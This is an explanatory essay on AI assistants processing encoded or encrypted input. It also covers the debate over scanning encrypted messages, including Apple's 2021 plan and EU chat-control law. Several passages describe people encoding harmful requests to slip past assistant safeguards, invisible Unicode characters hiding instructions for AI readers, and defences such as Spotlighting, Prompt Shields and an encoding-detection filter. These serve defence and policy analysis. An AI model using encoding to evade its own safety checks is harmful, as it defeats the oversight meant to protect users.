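# User privacy and harm monitoring when AI assistants process encoded content

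## What encoded content is, what people use it for, and who can read it

People give AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini requests in ordinary language, but also text that nobody can read at a glance, such as a block of characters copied from an email, a puzzle in cipher, a login token, a page of a relative's diary in a private code, or an encrypted file. Much of this material has a routine technical origin, but some of it contains a harmful request that the sender hopes nobody will notice.

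The company that runs an assistant, its provider, therefore has to decide whether the assistant should decode such text, refuse to handle it, or flag the conversation for further checking by a system or person outside it. The provider also has to decide how far it may monitor everybody's conversations to find the harmful ones. Governments, technology companies and cryptographers have argued for years over the related issue of scanning encrypted messages. Much of their argument concerns harmless people being wrongly accused and monitoring that spreads beyond its original purpose. How much of it applies to assistants depends on the kind of unreadable text, why people have it, and who can read it along the way.

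### Encoding and encryption

Encoding rewrites text in another form using a public rule, so anyone who knows the rule can read it. Encryption rewrites text so that only someone with a secret piece of information, called a key, can read it. Encoded and encrypted text can look alike.

Base64 is a familiar encoding that turns any file into characters that early email systems could carry. Those systems handled only unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation, so they could not carry a photograph unless it was encoded. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out the version in general use. Its table numbers 64 characters, with A to Z as 0 to 25, a to z as 26 to 51, the digits as 52 to 61, the plus sign as 62 and the slash as 63.

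Take the sentence "Tea is at four." A computer stores each of its fifteen characters as a number and writes each number as eight binary digits, or bits. The first three characters, T, e and a, have the numbers 84, 101 and 97:

`01010100 01100101 01100001`

Base64 keeps these 24 bits in order and moves only the gaps, to make four groups of six:

`010101 000110 010101 100001`

As numbers, the groups are 21, 6, 21 and 33, which correspond to V, G, V and h in the table. The rest of the sentence is encoded the same way, three characters at a time.

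| Characters | Numbers | Base64 |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | 21, 6, 21, 33 | VGVh |
| (space) i s | 8, 6, 37, 51 | IGlz |
| (space) a t | 8, 6, 5, 52 | IGF0 |
| (space) f o | 8, 6, 25, 47 | IGZv |
| u r . | 29, 23, 8, 46 | dXIu |

The whole sentence becomes `VGVhIGlzIGF0IGZvdXIu`, which has twenty characters instead of fifteen. To decode it, one looks up the number for each character, writes each number in six bits, joins the bits, splits them into groups of eight, and looks up the letter for each group. When the original length is not a multiple of three, one or two equals signs pad the end, which is why many Base64 strings end with them. No step is secret, and free web pages do the decoding instantly. Josefsson warns that base encoding visually hides a password but "does not provide any computational confidentiality".

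Encryption is different, as the one-time pad, a method from the age of the telegraph, shows. The sender strips the sentence to its eleven letters, TEAISATFOUR, and numbers the alphabet from 0 for A to 25 for Z. Sender and recipient share a key of eleven random letters, such as QWKDRMXBJHC. The sender adds each key letter to the matching message letter, going back to A after Z. For example, T (19) plus Q (16) makes 35, which wraps round to 9, or J. The full result is JAKLJMQGXBT. The recipient subtracts the key to recover the sentence.

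Someone who has only JAKLJMQGXBT cannot work out the message, even if they know the method. Trying every key does not help, because the key RWZAQFMFJBA turns it into SELLTHEBOAT, and other keys turn it into every other possible eleven-letter message. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that text encrypted with a one-time pad reveals nothing about the message except its maximum length, provided that the key is random, secret, at least as long as the message and never reused.

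Those conditions are inconvenient to meet, so everyday encryption uses short keys and relies on hard mathematical problems. It has not been proven secure in the same way, but nobody has published a practical way to undo the good methods without the key. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested language models on text encrypted with RSA, a widely used method, and they recovered none of the texts exactly. Those models are now old, but a newer one would need a mathematical breakthrough to do better.

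Pencil-and-paper ciphers also have keys, so they count as encryption, but they preserve patterns of the underlying language that often let a patient reader recover the text. AI has reduced the patience this requires. Carter Church, an engineer who needed to learn very little about code-breaking, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, as The Straits Times reported in *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). The model took six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a public list of unsolved historical ciphers, said in October 2026 that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Vals AI describes an old cipher whose key was the book that contained it. The cipher's numbers pointed to words in the book, and the first letters of those words spelled a prayer for King Charles II.

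Some hand ciphers remain unbroken, and Tomokiyo expects a few to stay that way for years because too little related material survives. *Rashid* (2026), which enciphers real languages to study how models learn an unfamiliar one, found that the model could not undo an unknown letter-for-letter substitution when the underlying language was also unknown. It kept guessing English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. That result dates from March 2026, before GPT-6, and can't be counted on to last.

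### Text that is unreadable for other reasons

A good deal of text that resembles code is only abbreviated, such as medical shorthand, chess notation, stock codes and teenagers' text messages. Henri Gatien Bertrand, who shared Napoleon's exile on Saint Helena, opened his diary entry for 20 January 1821 with "N. so. le mat. en cal". Futility Closet's *For Short* (2022) explains that this is abbreviated French for "Napoleon goes out in the morning in a carriage".

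Hidden text is text that one reader cannot see. A crude example is white letters on a white page. Unicode, the international catalogue of characters, includes some that most screens do not draw but software still receives. In September 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described a detector for such characters in email, which they had built with hidden instructions to AI assistants in mind. The first version kept detecting harmless messages, all of which contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, because those three emojis use the same invisible characters. Once the researchers excluded the flags, most of what remained came from mail-security systems and from people testing or studying the technique. The detector then caught a huge phishing campaign that did the reverse, using words that recipients could read but a filter might miss.

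Using a private code word hides what a message refers to without changing its letters. If two friends have agreed that "tea" means a surprise party, an outsider can read "Tea is at four" without learning about the party. The outsider would have to get the meaning from the friends or from the context, because no rule or key can decode it from the letters.

Rare languages and scripts involve no concealment. Most English-speaking reviewers cannot read Amharic, but millions of people read it every day.

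The term for all of this is opaque input, which means anything given to an assistant that a particular reader (a person, a filter or the model itself) cannot understand as it stands. The definition depends on the reader because one reader may understand text that another cannot.

### What people use it for

Much of the Base64 that people send to assistants was encoded automatically by software. Someone who suspects that an email is fraudulent might paste in its full source and ask whether it is genuine. The source includes any attachments, which the mail program encoded in Base64. A web developer whose customers keep getting logged out might paste in a login token, the string that a website gives a browser as proof of who has logged in. One common kind of token is encoded text with a signature attached, and decoding it may show that it expires after five minutes instead of the intended five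 hours. Program logs and configuration files also contain encoded certificates, icons and passwords because these formats, like email, accept only text.

People in this position may not know what they are sharing. In 2006, Josefsson described a user who reports the details of a network exchange to illustrate some other problem and reveals her password because she doesn't realise that the encoding fails to protect it. An assistant is now an obvious place to paste such an exchange, and if it decodes the string, it can warn her. But a monitoring system that routinely decodes every string will collect passwords from people who never meant to send them.

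Security analysts decode hostile text as part of their job. Malicious programs often carry some of their instructions in encoded form, and an analyst who finds such a string on a company's server wants to know what it does. The decoded text will look harmful because it is harmful, but nothing in the string shows that the person asking about it is trying to stop it.

Other people use codes because they enjoy them. Teachers set simple ciphers as exercises, and designers of escape rooms and treasure hunts write clues in them. In August 2025, Ruth Selman of Britain's National Archives published a coded letter of 1670 from the court of Louis XIV as a public challenge. Selman's *Secret diplomatic message deciphered after 350 years* reports that two people had sent her working solutions by late September. The letter contained court gossip. Lewis Carroll devised four ciphers between 1858 and 1868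 and used some of them in letters to friends. He called one of them unbreakable, although Friedrich Kasiski had published a way to break ciphers of that kind five years earlier.

People also use private ciphers to protect intimate writing. Anyone who handles a postcard can read it, and some senders in the past wrote theirs in simple substitution ciphers. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* used a collection of these postcards, which two of OpenAI's models were asked to transcribe and decipher. A grandchild who inherits a diary in a homemade cipher may ask an assistant for the same help, but so may a jealous husband who has found his wife's diary, and the text they submit could be identical.

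Journalists have stronger reasons for secrecy. A reporter may receive encrypted documents from a source who would lose a job, or worse, if the wrong person read them. The reporter might ask an assistant why a file will not open and paste in the first lines of the encrypted block without sharing the key. A simpler precaution is to replace names in a draft before asking for help with it, for example by changing an official's name to "Source 1" and a ministry's to "the agency". Personnel managers do the same with complaints, and doctors with case notes. They do this to keep the names from the provider, not because they distrust the model's answers, and many of their jobs require it.

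Providers also use encoding. Microsoft offers customers building on its AI services an optional feature called Spotlighting, which converts outside documents to Base64 before the model receives them. The conversion marks the documents as less trustworthy than the user's own words, so the model is less likely to follow instructions planted in them. A known side effect is that the model sometimes mentions the encoding without being asked.

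Some people have also used encoding to get harmful requests past an assistant's safeguards.

The share of encoded text that people use for honest purposes is unknown. There appears to be no published count of encoded text in real assistant conversations, harmful or harmless, and the large collections classify conversations in other ways. *WildChat* (2024) gathered just over a million real exchanges with ChatGPT and sorted them into categories such as creative writing and coding. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) used a later version of that collection, with 3.2 million conversations, and found computer code in 18.4% of them. Encoded strings probably appear more often in those conversations than in others, but the percentage can't show how often, because a program in a reply is very different from a Base64 string in a request. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers ChatGPT messages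 up to September 2026, also by topic and purpose. It leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where logs and tokens must be most common. Claims that encoded text is mostly innocent or mostly suspect therefore rest on cases like those above.

### One message and its readers

Suppose a user types "What does this say?" and pastes in `VGVhIGlzIGF0IGZvdXIu`. The message travels to the provider over an encrypted connection, so the operator of a café's wireless network cannot read it, but that protection ends at the provider's machines. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines end-to-end encryption as keeping data encrypted until it reaches its final destination. With an ordinary assistant, the provider's computers are that destination, so even end-to-end encryption would not prevent the provider from reading the message.

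There, the message may go through a classifier, a program that scores how likely content is to belong to a forbidden category. Microsoft's Prompt Shields checks the user's words for attempts to get around the system's rules, and encoding is one of its four categories of attack. It reports whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered the message. The customer chooses whether a detection blocks the request or only adds a note to it.

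A classifier of this kind is often smaller than the model it guards, and may be unable to decode a string that the model reads easily. It can still detect that the string is encoded. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes a filter that does this using the way language models split text into pieces called tokens. Everyday words stay whole or nearly so, while encoded text breaks into many short fragments. Zychlinski and Kainan rewrote each of about 20,000 English prompts in five encodings, and distinguished the rewritten prompts from the originals with better than 99% accuracy. The basic test did much worse on Chinese and Arabic, which also break into short fragments, so they had to add a second test to distinguish those scripts from encoded English. Their filter detects only encoding, so it would stop the invitation to tea as readily as a threat. Because they made the encoded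 prompts themselves, their accuracy figure doesn't show how often an alarm in real traffic would point to anything harmful. A provider can go further and train a classifier to block coded exchanges.

If the message passes, the model reads it and replies that tea is at four. The content is now in the conversation in plain English, where any later check can find it. If the user had also asked for the answer in Base64, a simple filter could not have read the message or the reply.

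The provider then usually stores the conversation, if only so that the user can return to it. Stored conversations can be analysed on a large scale without anyone reading them. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper summarised by the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations with personal details removed, and no member of the research team saw what any user had written. The same method could look for other things. Whoever holds the record can also try to decode it later with newer models. A diary page in a homemade cipher that no available model could read when its owner uploaded it in 2024 may be readable by the models of 2026.

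A flag may send the conversation to human review, where the provider's staff or contractors read it. The reviewer sees twenty characters that look meaningless, followed by a readable reply. Without the reply, a reviewer who recognised Base64 could decode the string in a few seconds, but one who didn't might never decode it. Police or a court may also demand stored records, and a provider may report a user on its own initiative, which is called a referral. In both cases, the authorities receive what the provider holds, along with any interpretation the provider has added.

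The sentence about tea would fare differently at these stages in its other forms.

| Form of the sentence | Simple English keyword filter | Current model | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | Misses it unless the system decodes first | Reads it | Reads it after decoding, or from the model's reply |
| Pencil-and-paper cipher | Misses it | Often solves it, given enough text | Seldom solves it unaided |
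| Strong encryption, key withheld | Misses it | Cannot read it | Cannot read it |
| Invisible characters | Depends on how the system prepares the text | Can read it from the raw text | Sees nothing on the screen |
| Agreed code word | Reads the words, misses the meaning | Same, unless the context gives it away | Same |
| Uncommon language | Misses it | Often reads it | Needs a translator |

A provider can combine all three readers. For example, it can decode Base64 before the filter runs, or have the model translate for the reviewer. So most opaque input is unreadable only to part of the provider's system, and only until the provider adds a step to decode or translate it. Strong encryption does prevent the provider from reading the content if the user withholds the key. Names and meanings that only the user knows can also prevent this, but less reliably. A few services also run in sealed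 hardware designed to stop the operator from reading the data being processed.

If a user withholds the key, the assistant cannot read the content and so cannot summarise, translate or correct it. A user who wants that help has to supply the key or the plain text, and in an ordinary service the provider also receives whatever the assistant receives.

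## The dispute over scanning encrypted messages, and how an assistant differs from a messenger

The company behind an encrypted messenger such as Signal or WhatsApp receives much less. These services use end-to-end encryption between users' devices, so the company has no key and cannot read any message, including one that contains a photograph of a child being abused. Police forces and child-protection organisations still want companies to find such photographs. The main proposal is for the user's phone to check for them before a message is sent.

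### How a phone can scan before it encrypts

Client-side scanning means checking content on the user's own device before the device encrypts and sends it. The best-known form looks for pictures that a child-protection organisation has already confirmed to be illegal. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the process roughly as follows.

1. The company chooses a program that reduces a picture to a short fingerprint, called a hash. It needs a kind of hash that survives resizing and recompression, because pictures go through both as people pass them around.
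2. A child-protection organisation, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, supplies a list of hashes of confirmed abuse images. The company never has to hold the images, which in many countries would be a crime.
3. The company installs the list on users' phones with an ordinary software update.
4. Each phone fingerprints the user's pictures and compares the results with the list. This comparison is hash matching.
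5. After one match, or after a set number of them, the phone alerts the company. A program on the company's server usually checks the picture again, and then an employee may look at it.
6. If the employee confirms the match, the company reports the user to the child-protection organisation or the police, depending on local law.

Companies have long done most of their scanning on their own servers, checking email attachments and other content they can read. Client-side scanning moves the list of material to look for, and the comparison against it, onto the phone.

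Hash matching detects only pictures that closely resemble one on the list. A father's new photograph of his daughter in the bath would almost never match. To find abuse images that nobody has catalogued, or an adult grooming a child by text, a company needs a classifier, which works on new material but might well flag the bath photograph. The difference matters for assistants because there is no list of known illegal questions to match against.

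### Apple's plan of 2021

In August 2021 Apple announced the first concrete design for worldwide use, potentially on more than a billion devices. The phone would scan only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage, so users could avoid scanning by turning iCloud Photos off. A hash could go on the list only if child-protection organisations in two different countries had supplied it. Cryptography would prevent the phone from detecting a match, and Apple from seeing any matching picture until an account had thirty. Apple's server could then open low-resolution copies and run a second, secret hashing program on them, and an employee would review the result before Apple reported anyone. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

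The threshold contributed a great deal to that figure, because one harmless photo might match by accident but thirty in the same account almost certainly would not. The figure did not cover sabotage. A version of Apple's hashing program was already in iPhone software, and outsiders extracted it in about two weeks. Within 48 hours after the extracted program was published, people had made harmless pictures with the same hashes as other pictures they had chosen, and they released a tool for making more. To get someone reported, an attacker would still have had to put thirty such pictures in that person's photo library, and then fool the second program and the reviewer.

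Abelson and colleagues were more worried that Apple could lower the threshold or add to the list, and that a government could press it to do so, a problem that extra checks could not fix. They pointed out that Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres under a state-owned company's control, and had removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it also announced optional end-to-end encryption for stored photos. In August 2023 Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, told a campaign group that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance, as the plan's critics had argued.

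### The European rules up to December 2026

European law protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, and since December 2020 that protection has covered messaging apps and webmail. Companies that wanted to keep scanning for child abuse therefore needed an exemption, and in 2021 the EU gave them a temporary one that allowed scanning but didn't require it. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo currently scan voluntarily.

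The exemption was supposed to last until a permanent law replaced it. The European Commission proposed that law in May 2022, but governments and the European Parliament could not agree on it. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reported that talks on prolonging the exemption collapsed on 16 March 2026. The exemption lapsed on 3 April.

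The Council of the EU, which represents the governments, then sent Parliament a text to revive it. On 9 July, members voted 314 to 276 to reject the text, with 17 abstentions, but the rejection failed because at that stage of EU lawmaking it needed a majority of all members, present or not, which was 361 votes. Members amended the text to exempt messages with past, present or future end-to-end encryption, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). A motion to reject the amended version then failed by 276 votes to 286.

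The Council accepted the amended text on 23 July, and the exemption now runs until 3 April 2028. In the preamble to the Council of the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the legislators concede that even voluntary scanning interferes with every user's privacy, so they attach conditions. Companies should use the least intrusive technology available, scan text only for patterns that give concrete reasons to suspect abuse, delete what they no longer need, and publish their error rates each year. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* notes that accepting the exception for encrypted messages did not commit the Council to the same exception in the permanent law.

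The permanent law remains unfinished. The Commission's original proposal covered encrypted messages and would have let authorities order companies to scan. Governments removed the general obligation to scan from their own version in November 2025. Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that a sixth round of talks ended in late September 2026 without agreement on private chats. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net community, 2026) describes the positions in November. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wanted to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require approval in advance.

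Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. On 1 December, however, the French outlet Contexte published a leaked proposal from Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, to remove the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. According to Reuter, the German Bar Association warned that companies might then be able to scan on the device. In *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, Breyer (2026), a former member of Parliament who campaigns against the law, publicised an open letter from nearly 600 scientists urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. National ambassadors met on 2 December with important points still open, and the negotiators are due to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary exemption stays in force.

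### The case against scanning phones

The fourteen people who wrote *Bugs in our Pockets* include Whitfield Diffie, a founder of modern cryptography, and Ronald Rivest, whose initial is the R in RSA. Their case rests on these premises:

- A phone is a private space. It holds notes, photographs and drafts that the owner may never have meant to share.
- A scanner on every phone searches everyone, without a warrant or any reason for suspicion.
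- Only a policy decision limits the scanner to its first target. The list has to stay secret when the pictures behind it are illegal, so users cannot check what the scanner is looking for.
- A scanner on the phone helps attackers, who can take it apart, learn to evade it, make harmless pictures that set it off, or exploit its bugs to break into the phone.
- Offenders who are determined to escape it will do so, which makes the benefit doubtful.

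They conclude that nobody can reasonably claim that the risk is "necessary and proportionate". The phrase refers to the proportionality test, which requires an intrusion to have a legitimate aim, serve that aim, be needed for it and do more good than harm. They would allow only court-authorized searches of particular suspects. Errors add to the harm, because even a small error rate produces a great many false alarms when people send billions of messages a day.

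The technical premises are well supported. In an experiment that Abelson and colleagues cite, researchers altered pictures almost imperceptibly, and 99.9% of them escaped detection. China required a scanning program called Green Dam on new computers from 2009. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for political terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them. It was so badly written that any website its users visited could take over their computers.

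Green Dam is weaker evidence about democracies, since the Chinese government wanted political censorship from the start. The premise about determined offenders also leaves out careless ones. *Bugs in our Pockets* itself mentions that Facebook reported more than 20 million suspected cases in a single year. The people behind those reports were using a service that could read their messages, although they could have installed an encrypted one for free. A scanner could still catch many careless people even if everyone else evaded it.

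The premise about private space applies beyond phones. Abelson and colleagues classify a system by whether people are meant to use it as a private space, wherever its hardware is. They treat a home file server and an encrypted messenger as private, a blog as public, and online backups as somewhere in between. By that test, an assistant on a distant server could also count as private, even though no scanner runs on the user's phone.

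### The case for scanning

Levy and Robinson were technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its parent agency GCHQ when they wrote *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), but they stressed that they were not stating government policy. On services whose content a company can read, software already finds known abuse images and signs of grooming, moderators check them, and national bodies pass them to the police. End-to-end encryption prevents most of this work. Levy and Robinson do not accept that society must choose between "safe spaces for child abusers" and insecurity for everybody.

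Their main complaint is that the debate treats online child abuse as one problem, offenders swapping pictures. They distinguish seven: teenagers consensually exchanging naked pictures of themselves; other people forwarding an abuse video in disgust or as a bad joke; and offenders trading material, talking in pairs, organising in groups, grooming children, and paying to watch and direct live abuse. A measure that is useless against one of these may work against another.

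They use this to answer three objections. Someone could make harmless pictures that trigger the scanner, but a match must pass several independent checks before it reaches the police, and an offender grooming a child gains nothing from such a picture. The scanner's makers could extend its list to other subjects, but child-protection organisations could agree on one list, with cryptographic guarantees about its contents that the public can check and auditors can inspect in private. Offenders could disable the scanner on their own phones, but the children they are grooming have no reason to disable it on theirs.

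Levy and Robinson's most original proposal addresses that last case. A language model on the child's phone would look for signs of grooming and warn her, and she could report the conversation to a moderator. Nothing would reach the company unless she sent it. *Bugs in our Pockets* objects above all to software that works against the phone's owner, and this software would work for her. Levy and Robinson acknowledge that a mistaken warning could still damage an innocent friendship.

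Child-protection bodies argue for the interests of the children in the pictures, who are harmed again each time the pictures are shared. The Internet Watch Foundation argued in November 2025 that hash matching is effective, already in use and respectful of privacy. A coalition of children's rights advocates wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming. ACT's *Policymakers can protect children without breaking the internet* (2026) quotes the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that AI-generated abuse videos rose 26,395% in 2025. A rise that large must start from a low number, but newly generated videos are hard for hash matching to catch because they aren't on any list until someone has found them.

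Figures for what scanning achieves need careful reading. The EPP Group's *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, from the centre-right group in the European Parliament, puts the loss while the exemption had lapsed at up to 55,000 reports a day. That is a count of reports, and one video that spreads widely can produce thousands of them. Levy and Robinson give figures for 2021 that show how much the number shrinks:

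| Stage, 2021 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports that NCMEC received | 29.4 million |
| Reports it passed to Britain's National Crime Agency | 102,842 |
| Of these, reports that went on to local police in Britain | 20,038 |
| People in Britain whom police arrested or who attended voluntarily | over 6,500 |
| Children whom British authorities safeguarded | over 8,700 |

The numbers in the British rows are smaller partly because Britain is one country among many. Levy and Robinson also say that nobody can yet trace individual reports to convictions, so some of those arrests would have happened without scanning. Even a modest share of 8,700 children is a substantial benefit, though, and opponents of scanning have to count it as a loss.

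The two papers agree on more of the engineering than their conclusions suggest. Levy and Robinson accept that a bad design could be catastrophic, and Abelson and colleagues praise Apple for publishing its design and delaying the launch. They disagree about whether the limits on scanning will last. A cryptographic guarantee can prove that nobody has secretly added a protest leader's photograph to a list of abuse images, but it can't prevent a parliament from openly voting for a second list.

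### Privacy when the encryption is intact

Client-side scanning leaves the encryption intact, as its supporters say, but whether it also preserves privacy depends on how privacy is defined. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2004 that people keep their privacy when information about them moves in the ways the setting leads them to expect, an idea she called contextual integrity. A patient who tells her doctor that she drinks too much can expect him to tell a liver specialist. If he tells her employer, he violates her privacy, even though nobody has stolen a file or deciphered anything.

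Nissenbaum describes any flow of information by five things: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Suppose a woman sends her sister a photograph of a rash. Even if the encryption between their phones worked, a scanner that mistook the photograph for an abuse image could send it to a new recipient, an employee of the phone company, on terms neither sister had accepted.

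Contextual integrity gives weaker grounds for objecting to hash matching in the ordinary case, when nothing matches and no picture reaches the company. People can still object that they don't expect their own phone to be used to report them. Nissenbaum also allows that a new flow of information can be right if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one. Many countries require doctors to report gunshot wounds, for instance. Child-protection groups can use the same theory, because circulating an abuse image spreads information about a child in a way that no decent norm permits.

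### What changes when the other party is an assistant

An ordinary AI assistant differs from an encrypted messenger in ways that affect both sides' arguments.

| | Encrypted messenger | Ordinary AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the content | The people in the conversation | The user and the provider |
| What the company does | Carries messages between people | Runs the model that reads and answers them |
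| Where harmful content comes from | Users | Users, and sometimes the provider's own model |
| Whose words monitoring exposes | Those of everyone in the conversation | The user's, and those of anyone the user quotes |
| What users expect | That the company cannot read along | Varies, and is still forming |

The objection that scanning defeats encryption does not apply to an ordinary assistant, because the provider already receives whatever the model reads. If the provider monitors on its own servers, it also avoids the dangers of putting a scanner on the phone. But supporters of scanning lose their premise too, because Levy and Robinson want to restore a protection that encryption took away, and encryption does not stop an assistant's provider from reading the content. The dispute is therefore about what else the provider may do with what it receives.

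An assistant's provider is a party to the exchange, which gives it a good reason to read messages, but only for certain purposes. A bank has to read a customer's letter to reply to it, and nobody calls that interception. If the bank also copied every letter to a fraud investigator, customers could reasonably object. Similarly, an assistant that decodes a Base64 string because the user asked what it says is doing what the user wants. If the provider then passes the decoded text to a reviewer or the police, that disclosure needs its own justification.

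European law seems to make a similar distinction. The exemption for scanning applies to services for communication between people, such as messaging and webmail. An exchange between a person and a program doesn't obviously fit that description, so an assistant's provider probably doesn't need the exemption to check ordinary conversations. General data-protection law still applies, but users of assistants may have less specific protection than users of webmail, even though they often write more freely to an assistant than to anyone they know.

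The objection to searching everyone without suspicion still applies to AI assistants. A provider that runs a classifier on all conversations also checks the teacher's cipher exercise and the analyst's malicious program. Reuter quotes Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, as saying that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become compatible with the rule of law just because companies do it voluntarily. He was talking about private messages, but AI providers also do much of their monitoring voluntarily. They can reply that customers who dislike it can leave, but that is a fair answer only if a comparable service offers better terms.

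AI providers have a stronger reason to check content than messenger companies do, because their own product may produce the harm. A messenger company only carries the message when one person sends another instructions for making a poison, but an assistant that decodes a disguised request can write the instructions itself. Checking for that is as much like a manufacturer's safety test as it is like surveillance.

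It also gives the provider a milder remedy. If the assistant refuses, the instructions are never written, even if nobody learns who asked for them. A messenger company has no equivalent when the users have written the harmful content themselves. Under the proportionality test, a provider that wants to report a user therefore has to explain why refusing was not enough. Sometimes it can, as when a user uploads a known abuse image or describes an assault that is still going on, because refusing does not help the victim.

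Evasion is also a weaker objection to monitoring an assistant. Two people who share abuse images over a messenger can work together to hide them from the company, but an assistant is the intended reader of the requests it receives, so a request it cannot read is useless to the sender. People have still got coded requests past filters that were worse than the model at decoding them. When monitoring runs on the provider's servers, attackers also have no copy of the program, so they can test it from outside but cannot take it apart as they did with Apple's.

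For honest users, the same secrecy is a disadvantage. Outsiders found the flaws in Apple's system because a copy of the hashing program was on their phones. They cannot examine a classifier on a provider's server in that way, or see when the provider changes the classifier's instructions. This makes the argument that users can't tell what a scanner is looking for stronger for assistants, and adds to the fear that monitoring will spread to new purposes. Levy and Robinson's remedy of a single audited list does not help much, because a conversation classifier has no list of forbidden texts to audit.

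For that reason, the Internet Watch Foundation's defence of hash matching applies only partly to assistants. It holds when someone uploads a catalogued picture, because the provider can make the same comparison as any photo service, but not when someone submits a paragraph in cipher, because a classifier or a person has to judge what the decoded words mean. In 2021 Abelson and colleagues pointed to Europol's list of some 5,000 suspicious words and predicted that, on every phone, it would flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists. Current models handle context far better than a word list does, but they cannot detect an intention that the text doesn't contain, so the grandchild and the jealous husband who submit the same diary page would still look alike to them.

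Monitoring a messenger exposes at least two people, including those who never agreed to the company's terms for scanning. An assistant conversation usually has one human participant, so fewer people are directly exposed. However, users paste in friends' messages, patients' notes and relatives' letters. Those people don't know that the provider has this material, and cannot object. In Nissenbaum's terms, the user has often broken the norms of the original setting before any monitoring begins. A referral can then pass a friend's confession to people whom neither the friend nor the user expected to see it.

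Privacy expectations are the hardest to compare, because encrypted messengers advertise that they cannot read messages and assistants make no promise that simple. A user may know from the terms of service that the provider checks conversations and still write as if nobody else will read them. People ask an assistant about a symptom or a failing marriage before they have told anyone else. Abelson and colleagues feared that scanning would make people afraid to write things down on their own phones. That concern is stronger for an assistant, because people use it to work out what they think. People who keep a diary in cipher already care a lot about who reads it, and they may be the first to stop asking an assistant for help with it.

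### Assistants inside encrypted messengers

Some messengers now include an assistant, so both cases can arise in the same chat. In 2025, Meta, which owns WhatsApp, described how a group member can ask Meta AI a question in the middle of a chat. Messages addressed to the assistant go to Meta, while the others remain end-to-end encrypted. Meta receives those messages because the assistant is one of their recipients, not because the encryption has failed.

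Suppose four cousins are planning their grandmother's birthday in a group chat, and one posts a line in the family's private cipher. Another forwards it to the assistant and asks what it means. The provider now holds the cipher text, the solution and perhaps the names of people who thought only three others could read the chat. The cousin who asked has agreed to this, but the one who wrote the line has not. So if the provider monitors the question as it would any other, its claim to be a party to the exchange is sound for the asker but weak for the writer.

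The narrowest solution is to send the assistant only what someone has selected, and to show everyone in the chat when this happens. WhatsApp also introduced a setting in 2025 that lets members of a chat stop one another from using its messages for AI features, but a member can still copy the text into a separate assistant. Meta has built other features, such as summaries of unread messages, to run in sealed hardware designed to prevent Meta from reading the messages.

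An assistant that runs entirely on the phone could summarise a chat, solve the family cipher, or, as Levy and Robinson propose, warn a child about grooming, all without sending the provider anything. But a model that can read every message on a phone has most of what client-side scanning requires. If the company added a way for the model to report what it found, all the objections in *Bugs in our Pockets* would apply. The scanner would also be far more capable than Apple's, which could recognise only pictures on a list. The model could read text in many languages and common encodings, and the company could change what it looked for by rewriting its instructions.

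## When an assistant should decode, refuse or flag

An assistant that receives opaque input has four main options, whether it runs on a phone or on the provider's servers. It can decode the text into plain wording. It can refuse, either by leaving the text undecoded or by reading it and declining the request inside. It can flag the conversation for outside review, as can a classifier running alongside it. Or it can ask the user a clarifying question, such as what the text is or which of two readings is right.

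An assistant can combine these options, for example by decoding a long document, summarising most of it, declining to explain one part and asking about a garbled line. Every option has drawbacks. A refusal leaves an honest user without help, a flag may let a stranger read a private conversation, and even decoding leaves a readable copy in the stored conversation.

### Decoding first and judging afterwards

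A simple policy is for the assistant to decode the text, if it can, and treat it as if the user had written it plainly. Encoding changes how a text looks but not what a reader can do with it. A request for help poisoning a neighbour's dog is equally dangerous in Base64 and in English, and a question about wine stains is harmless in both. Encoding a request should therefore neither benefit nor disadvantage the sender.

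OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, treats forbidden content that a model writes backwards, in cipher or in another language as if the model had provided it directly. It is more permissive about text that the user supplies. A model may translate, summarise or encode material that it would not have written itself, because the user already has it and simpler tools could do the conversion. The model must not fill in missing steps or correct harmful instructions, and the permission never covers sexual content involving minors. Decoding is the same kind of conversion, so an assistant could decode a malicious program for a security analyst and explain it, but should not repair a broken one.

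OpenAI's reasoning applies better to Base64 than to ciphers, because a user who could not break a cipher alone gains something when the assistant breaks it.

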